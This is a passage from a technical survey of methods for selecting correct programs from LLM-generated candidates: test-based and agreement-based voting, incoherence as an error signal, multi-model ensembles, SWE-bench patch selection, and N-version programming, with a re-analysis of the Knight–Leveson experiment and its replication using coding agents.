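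The simplest rule picks the program that passes the most tests. Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CVeDRL*, derive how reliable the tests must be for this to work. If p is the probability that a test's expected output is correct, their condition is

$$p \geq \frac{1 + \sqrt{\frac{2}{M} \ln\left(\frac{1-q}{1-q'}N\right)}}{1+c}$$

where M is the number of independent test suites, N the number of programs, c the average branch coverage, q the chance that any one program is correct, and q′ the chance of selecting a correct one. As M grows, the requirement falls toward 1/(1 + c). With 62% branch coverage, at least 62% of the expected outputs must therefore be right, however many tests the model writes.

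The tests Liu and colleagues examined fell well short of this. With two of the five models, choosing the program that passed the most tests did worse than choosing at random. For DeepSeek-Coder, accuracy fell from 65.3% to 58.2%, mostly on tasks with at least one correct candidate. CodeT beat random choice with all five models, probably because every program tends to fail a test with an arbitrary wrong answer, so the test doesn't favor any group.

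Liu and colleagues keep only the inputs from the tests, so wrong expected outputs can't affect the vote. With 200 programs per HumanEval task from GPT-3.5 Turbo, scoring programs by how often their outputs agreed solved 79.9% of tasks, compared with 78.0% for CodeT and 68.4% for the model alone. Giving more weight to agreement with programs that had cleaner style and simpler structure raised the result to 81.7%. In the original CodeT experiments, however, comparing outputs did much worse than using the tests. These results don't establish which method is better in general, because the two experiments used different models, and Liu and colleagues also gave partial credit and filtered out invalid inputs. Agreement can also be used to clean up the tests. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) reverses CodeT's procedure by discarding tests that appear invalid when compared with the candidate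 programs.

Cho and colleagues provide a broader comparison, with seven open models and ten programs per task. Averaging their results over the models gives:

| How the program is chosen | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 75.4% | 56.5% |
| The generator reads its own programs and picks one | 76.1% | 56.9% |
| Similarity of the code's text and syntax | 76.8% | 57.4% |
| Similarity of embeddings | 77.6% | 58.7% |
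| CodeT | 79.3% | 61.1% |
| SRank, which also compares overlap between CodeT's groups | 79.8% | 61.3% |
| Public examples, then symbolic execution | 82.6% | 64.7% |
| Selection ceiling | 87.3% | 70.4% |

The rules based on what the programs do beat those based on text or on the generating model's own opinion. Choosing by that model's opinion was less than one percentage point better than choosing at random, though a stronger or different model might judge better.

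Cho and colleagues' own method, in the second-to-last row, first removes every program that fails an example in the task description. Without that filter, its accuracy fell by 4.4 points on HumanEval+ and 4.0 on LiveCodeBench, leaving it slightly below CodeT on both. The number of tasks where the largest group was mostly wrong programs rose from 35 to 64 on HumanEval+ and from 78 to 151 on LiveCodeBench. A few examples from the person who wrote the task can therefore remove about half of these harmful majorities. The examples help only if they are correct, and HumanEval's task of computing a median has an error in its second example.

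### Low agreement as a warning

The size of the winning group can help indicate whether the vote chose a correct program, even when nobody knows the right answer. Jiang and colleagues found 119 cases in which their vote chose a wrong program although a correct one was available. In those cases the largest group averaged about 26 of the 50 programs, well below the typical 38 to 48. A developer who sees an unusually small winning group could add a test, clarify the request or have someone read the code.

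Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, give this signal a precise form. They define a model's incoherence on a task as the probability that two independently sampled programs return different outputs on a randomly generated input. Its error is the probability that one sampled program returns a wrong output. If two outputs differ, at least one must be wrong, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the two programs' error probabilities. Hence

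$$\text{incoherence} \leq 2 \times \text{error}$$

and half the incoherence is a lower bound on the error.

In the median example, the programs give a wrong output in 3 of 15 runs, an error of 0.2. If the three wrong programs return three different values on [1, 3], two programs drawn at random (possibly the same one twice) disagree on a random input with probability 0.24. With this incoherence, the error must be at least 0.12. If the three return the same value, the incoherence is 0.16 and the lower bound on the error falls to 0.08, though the true error is still 0.2. If all five programs took the upper middle element, the error would rise to 0.33 and the incoherence would be zero.

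Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on MBPP and HumanEval, with ten programs and 1,000 inputs per task. A model's programs disagreed on 69% of the MBPP tasks where it made errors, and on 66% of such tasks in HumanEval. Errors were less common when the programs agreed on every input tested, but an average of 19% of outputs were still wrong on MBPP, compared with 30% over all tasks. On HumanEval, the figures were 5% and 11%.

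Comparing more programs per task catches more errors, with diminishing returns. For GPT-4o on MBPP, comparing two programs per task caught 40% of the tasks with errors, ten caught 72%, and fifty caught 81%. Going from ten to fifty raised the cost for the whole benchmark from about $9 to $44. Sampling with more randomness also raised detection, from 54% at the lowest setting to 81% at the highest, because it made the programs more varied. However, more randomness can lower the quality of each program.

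In theory, the method has no false alarms, but only if every input is legal and has exactly one correct output. Two programs that return different valid orderings of a list would count as disagreeing, a problem discussed later with semantic triangulation.

Ravuri's method, functional clustering, groups programs that give identical outputs on model-written inputs. It returns a program from the largest group only if that group contains at least a chosen share τ of all the samples, and otherwise refuses to answer. The LiveCodeBench experiment used 219 tasks and 100 programs per task, half from GPT-4o and half from Claude 3 Haiku. A random program was correct 34.0% of the time. Always returning a program from the largest group raised this to 49.3%, against a ceiling of 66.7%.

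With τ set so that at most 2% of the returned answers were wrong, the method solved 31.1% of the tasks. With τ set for no errors, it solved 15.1%. Ravuri describes the first result as cutting the error rate from about 65% to 2%, but most of the reduction comes from declining to answer most tasks. Ravuri also chose the thresholds on the same tasks used to measure the error rates, so the error rates could be higher on new tasks. The thresholds don't carry over between benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench no wrong answer had a share above 0.57, while for HumanEval the thresholds ranged from 0.70 to 0.84. A developer would need already-checked programs from similar tasks to know how much agreement is enough.

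The thesis gives a mathematical guarantee for the rule. If a behavior's true share of the model's output is C, and C is below τ, the probability that it reaches the threshold in n samples is at most

$$\exp\left[-n\left(\tau \ln\frac{\tau}{C} + (1-\tau)\ln\frac{1-\tau}{1-C}\right)\right]$$

With 100 samples, a behavior with a true share of 20% has less than a 3 in 100,000 chance of reaching a 40% threshold. The threshold protects against mistaking a rare behavior for a common one, but not against an error that most of the model's programs share.

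Ravuri inspected the tasks on which the largest group was wrong and found that the mistakes that received many votes were overlooked constraints and unsuitable algorithms, such as a greedy method where the problem needs dynamic programming. These two kinds of mistake accounted for 31 of the 212 tasks that remained after excluding the 7 that accept several valid outputs. Slips such as off-by-one errors rarely received many votes.

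On HumanEval, four wrong programs passed the threshold set for 2% error, and all four came from misreading the task. One task asks for a list of integers sorted by the sum of their digits but doesn't explain how to treat minus signs. The expected solution counts only the first digit as negative, so −12 has a digit sum of −1 + 2 = 1. Most of the model's programs shared a different interpretation. After Ravuri added a clarifying sentence to each description, the model produced correct programs for all four tasks, with high agreement.

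## Pooling programs from different models

Programs sampled from one model can all reflect the same misreading of a task. A second model may not make that mistake, but if it is weaker, it also adds more wrong programs to the pool.

Suppose a strong model writes a correct program 90% of the time on four fifths of the tasks and never on the rest. A weaker model succeeds 60% of the time on the first group and 30% of the time on the second. If attempts at the same task are independent, two programs per task give:

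| | Two from the strong model | One from each model |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice is correct | 72.0% | 63.0% |
| At least one is correct (the selection ceiling) | 79.2% | 82.8% |

Mixing models makes the pool more likely to contain a correct program but lowers the average program's chance of being correct, so the better pool depends on the selection rule. Let s be the probability that the rule picks the correct program when only one of the two is correct. The strong model's pool solves 0.648 + 0.144s of the tasks, and the mixed pool solves 0.432 + 0.396s. The mixed pool solves more only if s is above about 0.86.

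### EnsLLM

*Enhancing LLM Code Generation with Ensembles* (Mahmud, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes EnsLLM, which takes one program from each of 14 models and returns the one most similar to the others. It discards programs with invalid syntax, then measures the similarity of each remaining pair in two ways.

The first measure is CodeBLEU, which compares programs without running them. EnsLLM uses the parts of it that compare syntax trees (how loops, conditions and calls are nested) and data flow (which variables depend on which others). The second measure uses CrossHair, a tool that searches by symbolic execution for inputs on which two Python functions behave differently. If CrossHair finds $d_{ij}$ such inputs for programs $P_i$ and $P_j$, their similarity is

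$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{CodeBLEU}(P_i,P_j)+\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{\min(10,\,d_{ij})}{10}\right)$$

EnsLLM adds up each program's similarity to all the others and returns the program with the highest total.

In the paper's example, the task is to write a binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving it. Two candidates do this, one with a loop and one with recursion, while a third checks every element in order. All three return the same results, so the behavioral half of the score can't separate them. The two binary searches have a CodeBLEU similarity of 0.8 to each other and 0.25 to the third program, so they total 1.525 each and the third totals 1.25. EnsLLM therefore rejects a program that would pass any test of its outputs. That is correct here because the task required a binary search, but the same rule would penalize an unusual correct solution to a task that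 left the method open. Rare bugs lower the behavioral score only slightly. The example also includes a faulty binary search, and although CrossHair finds two inputs on which its output differs from that of the correct versions, its behavioral similarity to them is still 0.8.

EnsLLM solved 90.2% of HumanEval and 50.2% of LiveCodeBench. GPT-4o, its best member on both, solved 83.5% and 43.4%. Perfect selection from the available programs would have reached 90.9% and 53.8%, so the rule chose a correct program on nearly every task that had one. But GPT-4o had one attempt per task, while EnsLLM had 14 programs to choose from. Mahmud and colleagues did not apply their rule to 14 programs from GPT-4o, which would have shown how much of the seven-point gain came from using different models. Functional majority voting gained more than seven points on LiveCodeBench with programs from a single small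 model, though it had 64 to choose from.

Pooling weak models did not make up for the lack of a strong one. The nine free models together solved 80.5% of HumanEval and 41.6% of LiveCodeBench, more than their best member (71.3% and 37.3%) but less than a single program from GPT-4o. Perfect selection among the nine would have reached only 83.2% and 44.1%, about the same as GPT-4o. Weak models did seem to help as voters. The paper gives the same scores under perfect selection for the best five models as for all 14, so the other nine solved no additional problems, but including them raised the actual scores from 87.2% to 90.2% and from 48.3% to 50.2%.

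Mahmud and colleagues attribute EnsLLM's success to models rarely making identical mistakes. They report that EnsLLM chose a correct program on all 121 HumanEval tasks where at least two models were right, and on 27 of the 28 where only one was. The second result would be surprising for a rule based on similarity, since a lone correct program has no other correct program to resemble. The counts also conflict with the models' scores. GPT-4o solved 137 tasks and GPT-4 solved 135, out of 149 that any model solved, so both must have solved at least 123 of the same tasks, which is more than the reported 121. The breakdown is therefore weak evidence about how often models share mistakes.

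### The popularity trap

Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues offer a better-matched comparison. Their ten open models come from five families and have roughly 7 to 16 billion parameters, the numerical values that a model learns in training. The researchers tested rules for choosing ten programs from the pool of 100 that these models wrote for each task, on the grounds that developers are unlikely to review more than ten patches. Besides Defects4J and LiveCodeBench, they used HumanEval-Java, a set of 164 bugs that each affect a single function. The table counts the tasks on which at least one tested program passed:

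| Programs tested | HumanEval-Java (164) | Defects4J (525) | LiveCodeBench (454) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten from the best single model | 122 | 112 | 155 |
| One from each of the ten models | 123 | 97 | 169 |
| Two from each of the five larger models | 127 | 116 | 168 |
| The ten most similar to the rest, by CodeBLEU | 69 | 25 | 103 |
| The ten least similar to the rest | 109 | 129 | 107 |
| The most diverse ten | 127 | 164 | 160 |
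| All 100 (the ceiling) | 141 | 205 | 185 |

The first three rows are the fairest test of mixing because each uses only ten programs. Taking one program from every model solved 14 more LiveCodeBench problems than the best model did, but fixed 15 fewer Defects4J bugs. Leaving out the five smaller models produced gains of 4 to 13 tasks on each of the three benchmarks. These figures probably overstate the benefit of mixing somewhat. The models generated programs by beam search, which keeps the most probable versions instead of sampling at random, so one model's ten programs were probably less varied than ten random samples would have been.

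Weak models contributed some solutions that stronger ones missed. The larger CodeLlama model fixed only 47 Defects4J bugs, including five that the other four larger models all failed to fix. Adding the five smaller models to the five larger ones raised the number of bugs fixed by at least one model from 181 to 205.

Choosing the programs most similar to the rest did badly on every benchmark and fixed only 25 bugs in Defects4J. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues call this the "popularity trap" because models often write similar-looking wrong programs, which are then selected for their similarity. In bug repair, the most typical output may also barely change the faulty code, though the researchers didn't test this explanation.

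The diversity rule starts with the most and least typical programs, then repeatedly adds the program that differs most from those already chosen. On Defects4J, the programs it selected solved 164 bugs, 80% of the ceiling. The rule had no such advantage on LiveCodeBench, where its selections solved 160 problems, compared with 169 when each model contributed an equal number of programs. The paper's main claim, that diversity achieves up to 95% of the ceiling, comes from HumanEval-Java with the five smaller models.

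When both models contributed equally, 17 of the 45 pairs fixed fewer Defects4J bugs than their better member did alone. Choosing ten diverse programs from each pair's 20 instead beat the better member for every pair on all three benchmarks. However, this method had twice as many programs to choose from as the single model did.

None of this tests how to choose a single program. Ten different programs give the tests up to ten chances to find a correct one, while ten near-copies give little more than one chance. Suppose the typical program is correct 40% of the time and unusual ones only 10%. Ten copies of the typical program would solve 40% of tasks, but ten independent unusual programs would solve about 65%. The unusual set is therefore better for a developer with good tests, while the typical program is better for one who has to pick a single program without tests.

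The study's consensus rules compare the programs' text and structure, not their outputs, so its results also don't refute functional majority voting. Programs that look alike can behave differently, and in Cho and colleagues' comparison, rules based on behavior did better than rules based on textual similarity.

### Disagreement as a reason to withhold code

A second model can also help by revealing that the first model's agreement with itself is unreliable. Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, measured how often a model repeats the same wrong behavior. They sampled six programs per task on the easy part of LiveCodeBench and looked at tasks where at least three were wrong. Five or six of the programs behaved identically on 31% of these tasks for GLM4-9B and 49% for Qwen3-8B. With three programs from each model, the figure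 fell to 6%. Any five programs in the mixed pool include some from both models, so the drop means that these two models rarely produced the same wrong behavior.

Their measure, ensemble semantic entropy, groups programs that give identical outputs on model-written inputs. If $\bar p_s$ is the share of programs in group s, averaged over the models, the version that needs only the programs themselves is

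$$H = -\sum_s \bar p_s \ln \bar p_s$$

The entropy is 0 when every program behaves the same way and rises as their behavior varies more. If one model's programs all make one mistake and another's all make a different one, each model has an entropy of 0 on its own, but the pool's entropy is ln 2, about 0.69. In general, the pool's entropy equals the average entropy within the models plus a term for the disagreement between them. If all the programs from both models make the same mistake, both terms are 0, so the entropy can't be used to detect it.

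To decide whether to release code, Wei and colleagues sampled 12 programs per task, either all from one model or six from each of two. They accepted a program from the largest group if the entropy was below a threshold and otherwise withheld the code. With the threshold set so that 5% of wrong choices got through, the share of correct choices accepted was:

| Main model | Alone | With a second model |
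|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 39.6% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 18.0% | 48.9% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 40.5% | 60.4% |

The 5% is a share of wrong programs, not of released ones. If half of the choices were correct, about 11% of the released programs in the first row would be wrong with Qwen3-8B alone, and 6% with the second model added.

The rates are relative to each pool's own correct choices, so they don't show whether a weaker partner made correct choices rarer. The thresholds were also set on the tasks used for scoring, whereas a developer would have to set them in advance. Entropy tracked correctness much better when the two models came from different families. Pairing gpt-oss-120B with the smaller gpt-oss model brought essentially no improvement.

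Wei and colleagues also tried grouping programs with CrossHair, which worked much worse than comparing outputs. It often timed out on complex programs, which then counted as equivalent. These timeouts may explain why the behavioral half of EnsLLM's score, used alone, did better than CodeBLEU on HumanEval (89.6% against 85.9%) but worse on LiveCodeBench (47.9% against 49.5%).

### Patches for real codebases

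Pools of different models were common near the top of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard in 2025. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) describes an entry from TRAE that scored 70.4% by having OpenAI's o1 select among patches from three other models. Devlo scored 70.2%, also with patches from three models. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) found that 94 of 133 entries reported using a single model, and that combinations of models often led the leaderboard until Anthropic's Claude 4 models appeared. In August 2025, an entry using only Claude 4 Sonnet scored 76.8%.

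A leaderboard can't show what mixing models contributes, because its entries differ in many other ways. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment in *TestGRAD*. They took finished patches from six leaderboard agents (systems that let a model explore and edit a codebase) and compared ways of choosing one patch per task.

Their method, TestGRAD, has a model read the project's existing tests, then add, update or delete tests and run them on every patch. It repeats this up to eight times, until at least one test passes on some patches and fails on others. A model then uses the result to choose a patch. Adding agents one at a time gave:

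| Agents in the pool | Random choice | TestGRAD | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.2% | 79.2% | 79.2% |
| 2 | 79.8% | 81.2% | 82.8% |
| 3 | 79.3% | 81.2% | 83.4% |
| 4 | 79.2% | 84.2% | 87.0% |
| 5 | 79.1% | 83.8% | 88.0% |
| 6 | 78.7% | 83.4% | 88.0% |

He and colleagues report that four agents together scored 5.0 points higher than the best single agent, but their figures suggest the gain is 3.8 points. A random choice between two agents scores the average of the two, so if the first solves 79.2% and the average is 79.8%, the second solves 80.4%. The fifth and sixth agents raised the highest possible score by one point but lowered the actual score, which can happen when extra candidates make selection harder.

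The four agents often failed on the same tasks. All four were right on 70.2% of tasks and all four were wrong on 13.0%. If their failures had been independent, all four would have been wrong on only about 0.2%. Selection mattered on the remaining 84 tasks. TestGRAD chose a correct patch on 70 of these (83%), while a random choice would have been right on about 54%.

He and colleagues found that selecting patches without running the code gained nothing. They were testing the approach in Augment Code's *#1 open-source agent on SWE-Bench Verified by combining Claude 3.7 and O1*, a vendor's account of its own system, which puts the gain from ensembling at 3–8%. They had a model score the same patches without running them, and with three different judging models the result was between 78.6% and 79.2%, no better than a random choice. Using poor tests was worse than using none, since TestGRAD's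 score fell to 75.0% when it had no chance to revise its tests.

A model that reads more than the patch can do slightly better. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare full records of the agents' work, including the results of their commands. Their method averages 20 possible grades, weighted by the probability the model gives each, instead of using only the most likely grade. This avoids ties, which affected about 27% of an ordinary judge's comparisons on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of long command-line tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the method solved 78.2% of tasks by choosing among patches from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. Opus alone solved 76.8%, and a perfect choice among the patches would have solved 84.4%.

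Models can also take turns working on a single patch, so there is no need to choose among several. SWE-bench (2025) reported that an agent alternating between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 within each run solved 333 of the 500 tasks, more than it solved with either model alone. Combinations that included Gemini 2.5 Pro brought no particular improvement.

### Mixing models or resampling the best one

None of these repository experiments compares a mixed pool with an equal number of attempts by its strongest member. The study by He and colleagues used patches from four agents, but only one from each. Kwok and colleagues did resample a single model, but on a different benchmark, Terminal-Bench, where choosing among five attempts by GPT-5.5 raised the score from 83.1% to 86.5%. This 3.4-point gain is larger than the 1.4 points their mixed pool gained over its best member, but the tasks and the number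 of attempts also differed. The result does show that a strong model's repeated attempts vary enough for selection to help.

Outside code, the matched comparisons conflict. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) tested systems in which one model combines several draft answers to general chat requests. The win rate was 65.7% when the drafts came from a single strong model and 59.1% when they came from several models, some of them much weaker. *Mixture-of-Models* (2026) tested a system in which models answer and vote over several rounds, and found that mixed groups beat the same procedure run on their best member alone. Differences in the strength of the weaker models could explain the conflict, as in the example with one strong and one weak model.

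For code, Wei and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of the computation needed to mix models and to resample the strongest one. In their system, two smaller models write five programs each and revise them using the task's public tests. If enough programs pass those tests and behave the same way, the system returns one of them. Otherwise it sends the task to a much larger model, Qwen3-Coder-485B, which writes 15 programs. This solved 86.1% of LiveCodeBench problems. Drawing 20 programs from the large model for every task, with similar revision and selection, solved 87.7% but took 2.8 times as much computation.

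Most of the saving comes from using small models first, which doesn't require mixing models. When only the better of the two small models wrote the first programs, the cost was slightly lower, but accuracy fell to 81.8%. The single model's programs agreed more often, so the system accepted programs for 77% of tasks at the first stage instead of 70%, and more of the accepted programs were wrong. Both versions used the same threshold, and a stricter one for the single model might have recovered some of the lost accuracy.

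A model grader can also score a mixed team above a team that passes more tests. In *AgentRoom* (2026), two coding agents work together in a shared workspace. On one task, pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents passed an average of 32.8 tests, compared with 16.0 for Sonnet with OpenAI's Codex and 22.0 for Sonnet with Gemini, but the model grading the work gave Sonnet and Codex the highest score. The mixed pairs had only three or four runs each, so the ranking could change with more data.

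Waiting for a better model has often raised scores more than pooling the current ones. On September 1, 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, for $1.29 per task, and two other models above 96%. All three are well above the 88.0% that perfect selection among He and colleagues' six agents would have reached. Some of that rise may come from fixes memorized during training, the problem that led OpenAI to stop reporting scores on this benchmark. Because these models leave at most 4% of tasks unsolved, the benchmark is no longer of much use for testing whether pooling helps the newest models.

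## Running several versions and voting on each output

The selection methods described so far keep one program and discard the rest, while N-version programming keeps several in use. Chen and Avizienis proposed it in 1978 as a software counterpart to redundant hardware. Separate teams write N versions of a program from one specification, every version runs on every input, and a voter selects the output that most of them return.

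Voting on each output can give correct outputs even when every version is faulty. Suppose three versions of the median function have one bug each. A takes the upper middle element of even-length lists, B ignores minus signs when sorting, and C removes duplicates before finding the median.

| Input | A | B | C | Majority | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 3] | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| [−5, 4, 10] | 4 | −5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
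| [7, 7, 9] | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| [1, 1, 4, 9] | 4 | 2.5 | 4 | 4 | 2.5 |

Each version is wrong on one of the first three lists, but the vote is right on all three. On the fourth list, unrelated bugs cause A and C to return the same wrong answer, 4, so the vote also returns 4.

The user has to run all the versions for as long as the system is in service, and every change in requirements has to be made in each version. The method has therefore mostly stayed in safety-critical systems, some of which use only two versions and stop when they disagree. In one Swedish railway system, a disagreement turned the signals red. Voting can also go wrong when several outputs are correct. If two trains approach a junction, either may go first, but voting on each signal separately could combine parts of two valid decisions into an invalid one.

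Language models make it easy to write several versions of a program. *Galapagos* (2024) describes an early system that used them to write variants of an existing function and proved the variants equivalent to it, as protection against compiler bugs. Equivalent variants repeat any mistake in the original function, so they can't protect against those mistakes. To do that, the versions have to fail on different inputs. If each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000, independently of the others, the majority is wrong on about three inputs in a million.

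### The Knight–Leveson experiment

In the best-known test of independence, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write the same program in Pascal without discussing it. The program decides whether to launch an interceptor at an object seen by radar. It checks 15 conditions on up to 100 points in a plane, such as whether some three points are too far apart to fit in a circle of a given radius. It then combines the results and returns 241 true-or-false values, including the launch decision.

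Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a version's 241 output values differed from those of a well-tested reference program. Six versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs.

If version i fails with probability $p_i$ and failures are independent, the probability that two or more versions fail on the same input is

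$$P_{\text{more}} = 1 - \prod_i (1-p_i) - \sum_i p_i \prod_{j\neq i}(1-p_j)$$

If these versions failed independently, more than one would fail on about 127 inputs in a million, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*. The observed number was 1,255, about 100 standard deviations higher. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

Some programmers had made the same mistake. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when comparisons use only six significant digits. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) also reports different mistakes that made programs fail on the same inputs, as A and C do in the median example.

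Voting still greatly reduced failures. In *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) calculated from the same data that a single version failed on an average of 698 inputs per million, while three versions voting by majority failed on 37, about a nineteenth as many. Without the worst version, the averages were 354 and 32.

Avizienis argued that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that Avizienis's group had not tested for independence, and that a NASA experiment with 20 versions had since rejected independence too. They stressed that they had concluded only that calculations assuming independence can overstate reliability, not that the method is useless.

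### Why separate versions fail together

Programs can fail together without their authors sharing anything but the task. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written version fails on input x. Two versions written separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so over all inputs the probability of a joint failure is

$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \text{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term is the rate at which two versions would fail together if their failures were independent. The second is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others. For example, suppose all failures fall on the hardest 1% of inputs, where each version fails 10% of the time. A single version then fails on one input in 1,000. Two versions fail together on one in 10,000, which is 100 times the rate expected under independence.

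Eckhardt and Lee published a theoretical analysis of this effect in 1985, and Littlewood and Miller later extended it to versions produced by two different methods (Bishop, 1995, *Review of Software Design Diversity*). If the methods have separate difficulties θ_A and θ_B, the variance becomes a covariance, which is negative when inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. So versions from two different models could, in principle, fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

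The launch program has another feature that makes failures coincide. Most of its conditions hold if at least one set of points passes some check, so a version that misjudges one set gives a wrong answer only if no other set passes. Whether another set passes depends on the input and not on the version. Suppose two versions make unrelated internal mistakes with probabilities a and b, and such mistakes change the output on a fraction P₀ of inputs. The versions fail with probabilities aP₀ and bP₀, and fail together with probability abP₀, which is 1/P₀ times the product of their failure rates. If mistakes change the output on 5% of inputs, joint failures are 20 times as common as they would be if the versions failed independently. Bishop estimates that this effect can multiply joint failures in the launch program by ten or a hundred, and suggests that the program may be close to a worst case.

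The specification is a third cause of shared faults, and Bishop considers it the main one in the early experiments. In one experiment on reactor shutdown software, only 12 of 104 faults came from the specification, but these were harder to find than the rest and made up 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. Knight and Leveson deny that their specification caused the shared faults they found, because an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities.

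### The same program written by coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students. They paired five agent products (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) with various models and had each of the 23 pairings write the program once each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of these 69 configurations, 48 produced a version that passed 200 acceptance tests, 12 produced no program to test, five produced one that crashed, and four produced one that ran but gave a wrong output.

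| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions admitted | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst version | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which two or more versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, expected under independence | 127 | 115 |
| Mean failures of a single version | 698 | 387 |
| Mean failures of a majority of three | 37 | 131 |

Ron and colleagues evaluated every possible group of three versions, 17,296 in all, on a million inputs, and counted a group as failing on an input when at least two of its members failed. 68.5% of the groups never failed, compared with 56.3% of single versions. They concluded that N-version programming with coding agents is a useful engineering strategy.

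In the last two rows of the table, the agents' versions were better than the students' on average, but groups of three agents' versions were worse than groups of three students' versions. Voting reduced failures by a factor of 19 for the students' versions and only 3 for the agents'. The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different reference programs and different random inputs.

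Most of the shared failures came from two of the 15 conditions, numbers 9 and 14. Both depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which is determined by the smallest circle that encloses them. Many versions instead computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three points. The circumcircle is larger only when the triangle has an angle over 90 degrees. For example, the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 1) fit in a circle of radius 2, but their circumcircle has radius 2.5. If the given radius is 2.2, a faulty version reports that the points don't fit.

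There is some doubt about this diagnosis. Condition 2 applies the same test to three consecutive points, yet none of the Rust versions failed on it, and Ron and colleagues don't explain why the mistake would affect only two of the three conditions.

### Where the gain came from

Ron and colleagues' totals are enough to reconstruct the fall from 387 failures to 131, which they don't break down. There were 121 pairs of versions that failed on identical sets of inputs. Sixteen versions that all failed on the same inputs would account for 120 of those pairs, leaving one other pair. No three versions failed together on more than 419 inputs, which suggests that the bug shared by the 16 causes failures on 419 inputs. The correlations between versions suggest that two others, including the worst one, had the same bug along with further faults, for a total of 18 versions with that bug.

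A group of three fails on the 419 inputs if at least two of its members have the bug. The number of such groups is

$$\binom{18}{2}\times 30 + \binom{18}{3} = 4{,}590 + 816 = 5{,}406$$

or 31.3% of the total. The remaining pair, if it shares a fault that shows on 10 inputs, adds 46 more groups. The sum is 5,452, exactly the number of groups that Ron and colleagues found to fail at all. The mean also matches:

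$$\frac{5{,}406 \times 419 + 46 \times 10}{17{,}296} = 130.99$$

Nearly all the failures that remained after voting therefore came from one bug. Voting does little against it because 37.5% of the versions have the bug, and in 31.3% of the groups most of the versions have it. Using groups of five would lower the share of such groups only to 26.6%. Bishop found that no fault appeared in more than 4 of the students' 27 programs, which probably explains why voting worked better there.

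Much of the improvement over single versions came from outvoting one bad program. The worst version's 10,469 failures contribute 218 to the single-version mean of 387. Without that version, single versions average 173 failures and groups of three average 123, so voting reduces failures by 29% instead of 66%. More testing would have removed the bad version with less effort. It fails on about 1% of inputs, so it had only a 12% chance of passing the 200 acceptance tests and would almost certainly have failed a set of 1,000.

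The worst version also distorts the test of independence. It fails so often that it would fail on the same input as another version by chance about 85 times, which accounts for most of the 115 coincident inputs expected. Without it, the expected number falls to about 31, while the observed number, 429, hardly changes. The correlation is therefore much stronger than the ratio of 429 to 115 suggests. Among the 13 Pascal versions, independence predicts 2.7 coincident inputs, but Ron and colleagues observed 419, the same number as among the Python versions and among the Rust versions. Changing the language or the agent did not remove the bug, and 87 of the 121 identical pairs came from different agents. The specification has been public since the 1980s, so the models may have learned from the same published solutions.

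Treating a disagreement as a warning works better against such a bug than accepting the majority's output. If the system runs two versions and stops when they differ, the bug goes unnoticed only when both have it, which is true of 13.6% of pairs. If developers run three versions on many inputs before release and investigate every difference, they miss the bug only when all three have it, which is true of 4.7% of groups of three. Bishop makes the same point about testing older systems, where a majority vote could hide a fault shared by two of three versions.

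These results don't compare voting with using only the best agent. All 11 admitted Codex versions ran without failure, so voting would have had nothing to correct for a developer who used only Codex. But this is known only in hindsight, from one specification and one run of each configuration, and a different agent might have done best on another program.

### How far the specification was to blame

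Ron and colleagues trace most of the shared faults to weaknesses in the specification. The circle bug is poor evidence for this. Under the specification, the program must check whether three points can "be contained within or on a circle", which is difficult to implement but not ambiguous.

A smaller group of faults does come from the specification. Conditions 3 and 10 test whether an angle is less than π − ε or greater than π + ε, for a given tolerance ε. The glossary allows programmers to measure the angle in either direction because the result will supposedly be the same. But the result can differ, because the specification also requires them to compare numbers to six significant digits. For example, if ε = 3 and the angle measured one way is 0.141591, it is compared with 0.141593 and the condition holds. Measured the other way, both numbers are 6.14159 to six digits, so they count as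 equal and the condition fails.

Versions written by one of the Gemini models failed for this reason. They followed the specification, but the reference program measured the angle in the other permitted direction. If most versions in a group measured it in the same direction, a vote would select that direction, even though nothing in the specification makes it more correct. Correcting the specification would fix the problem, and disagreement between versions can show where it needs correcting.

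### Twelve models on 224 problems

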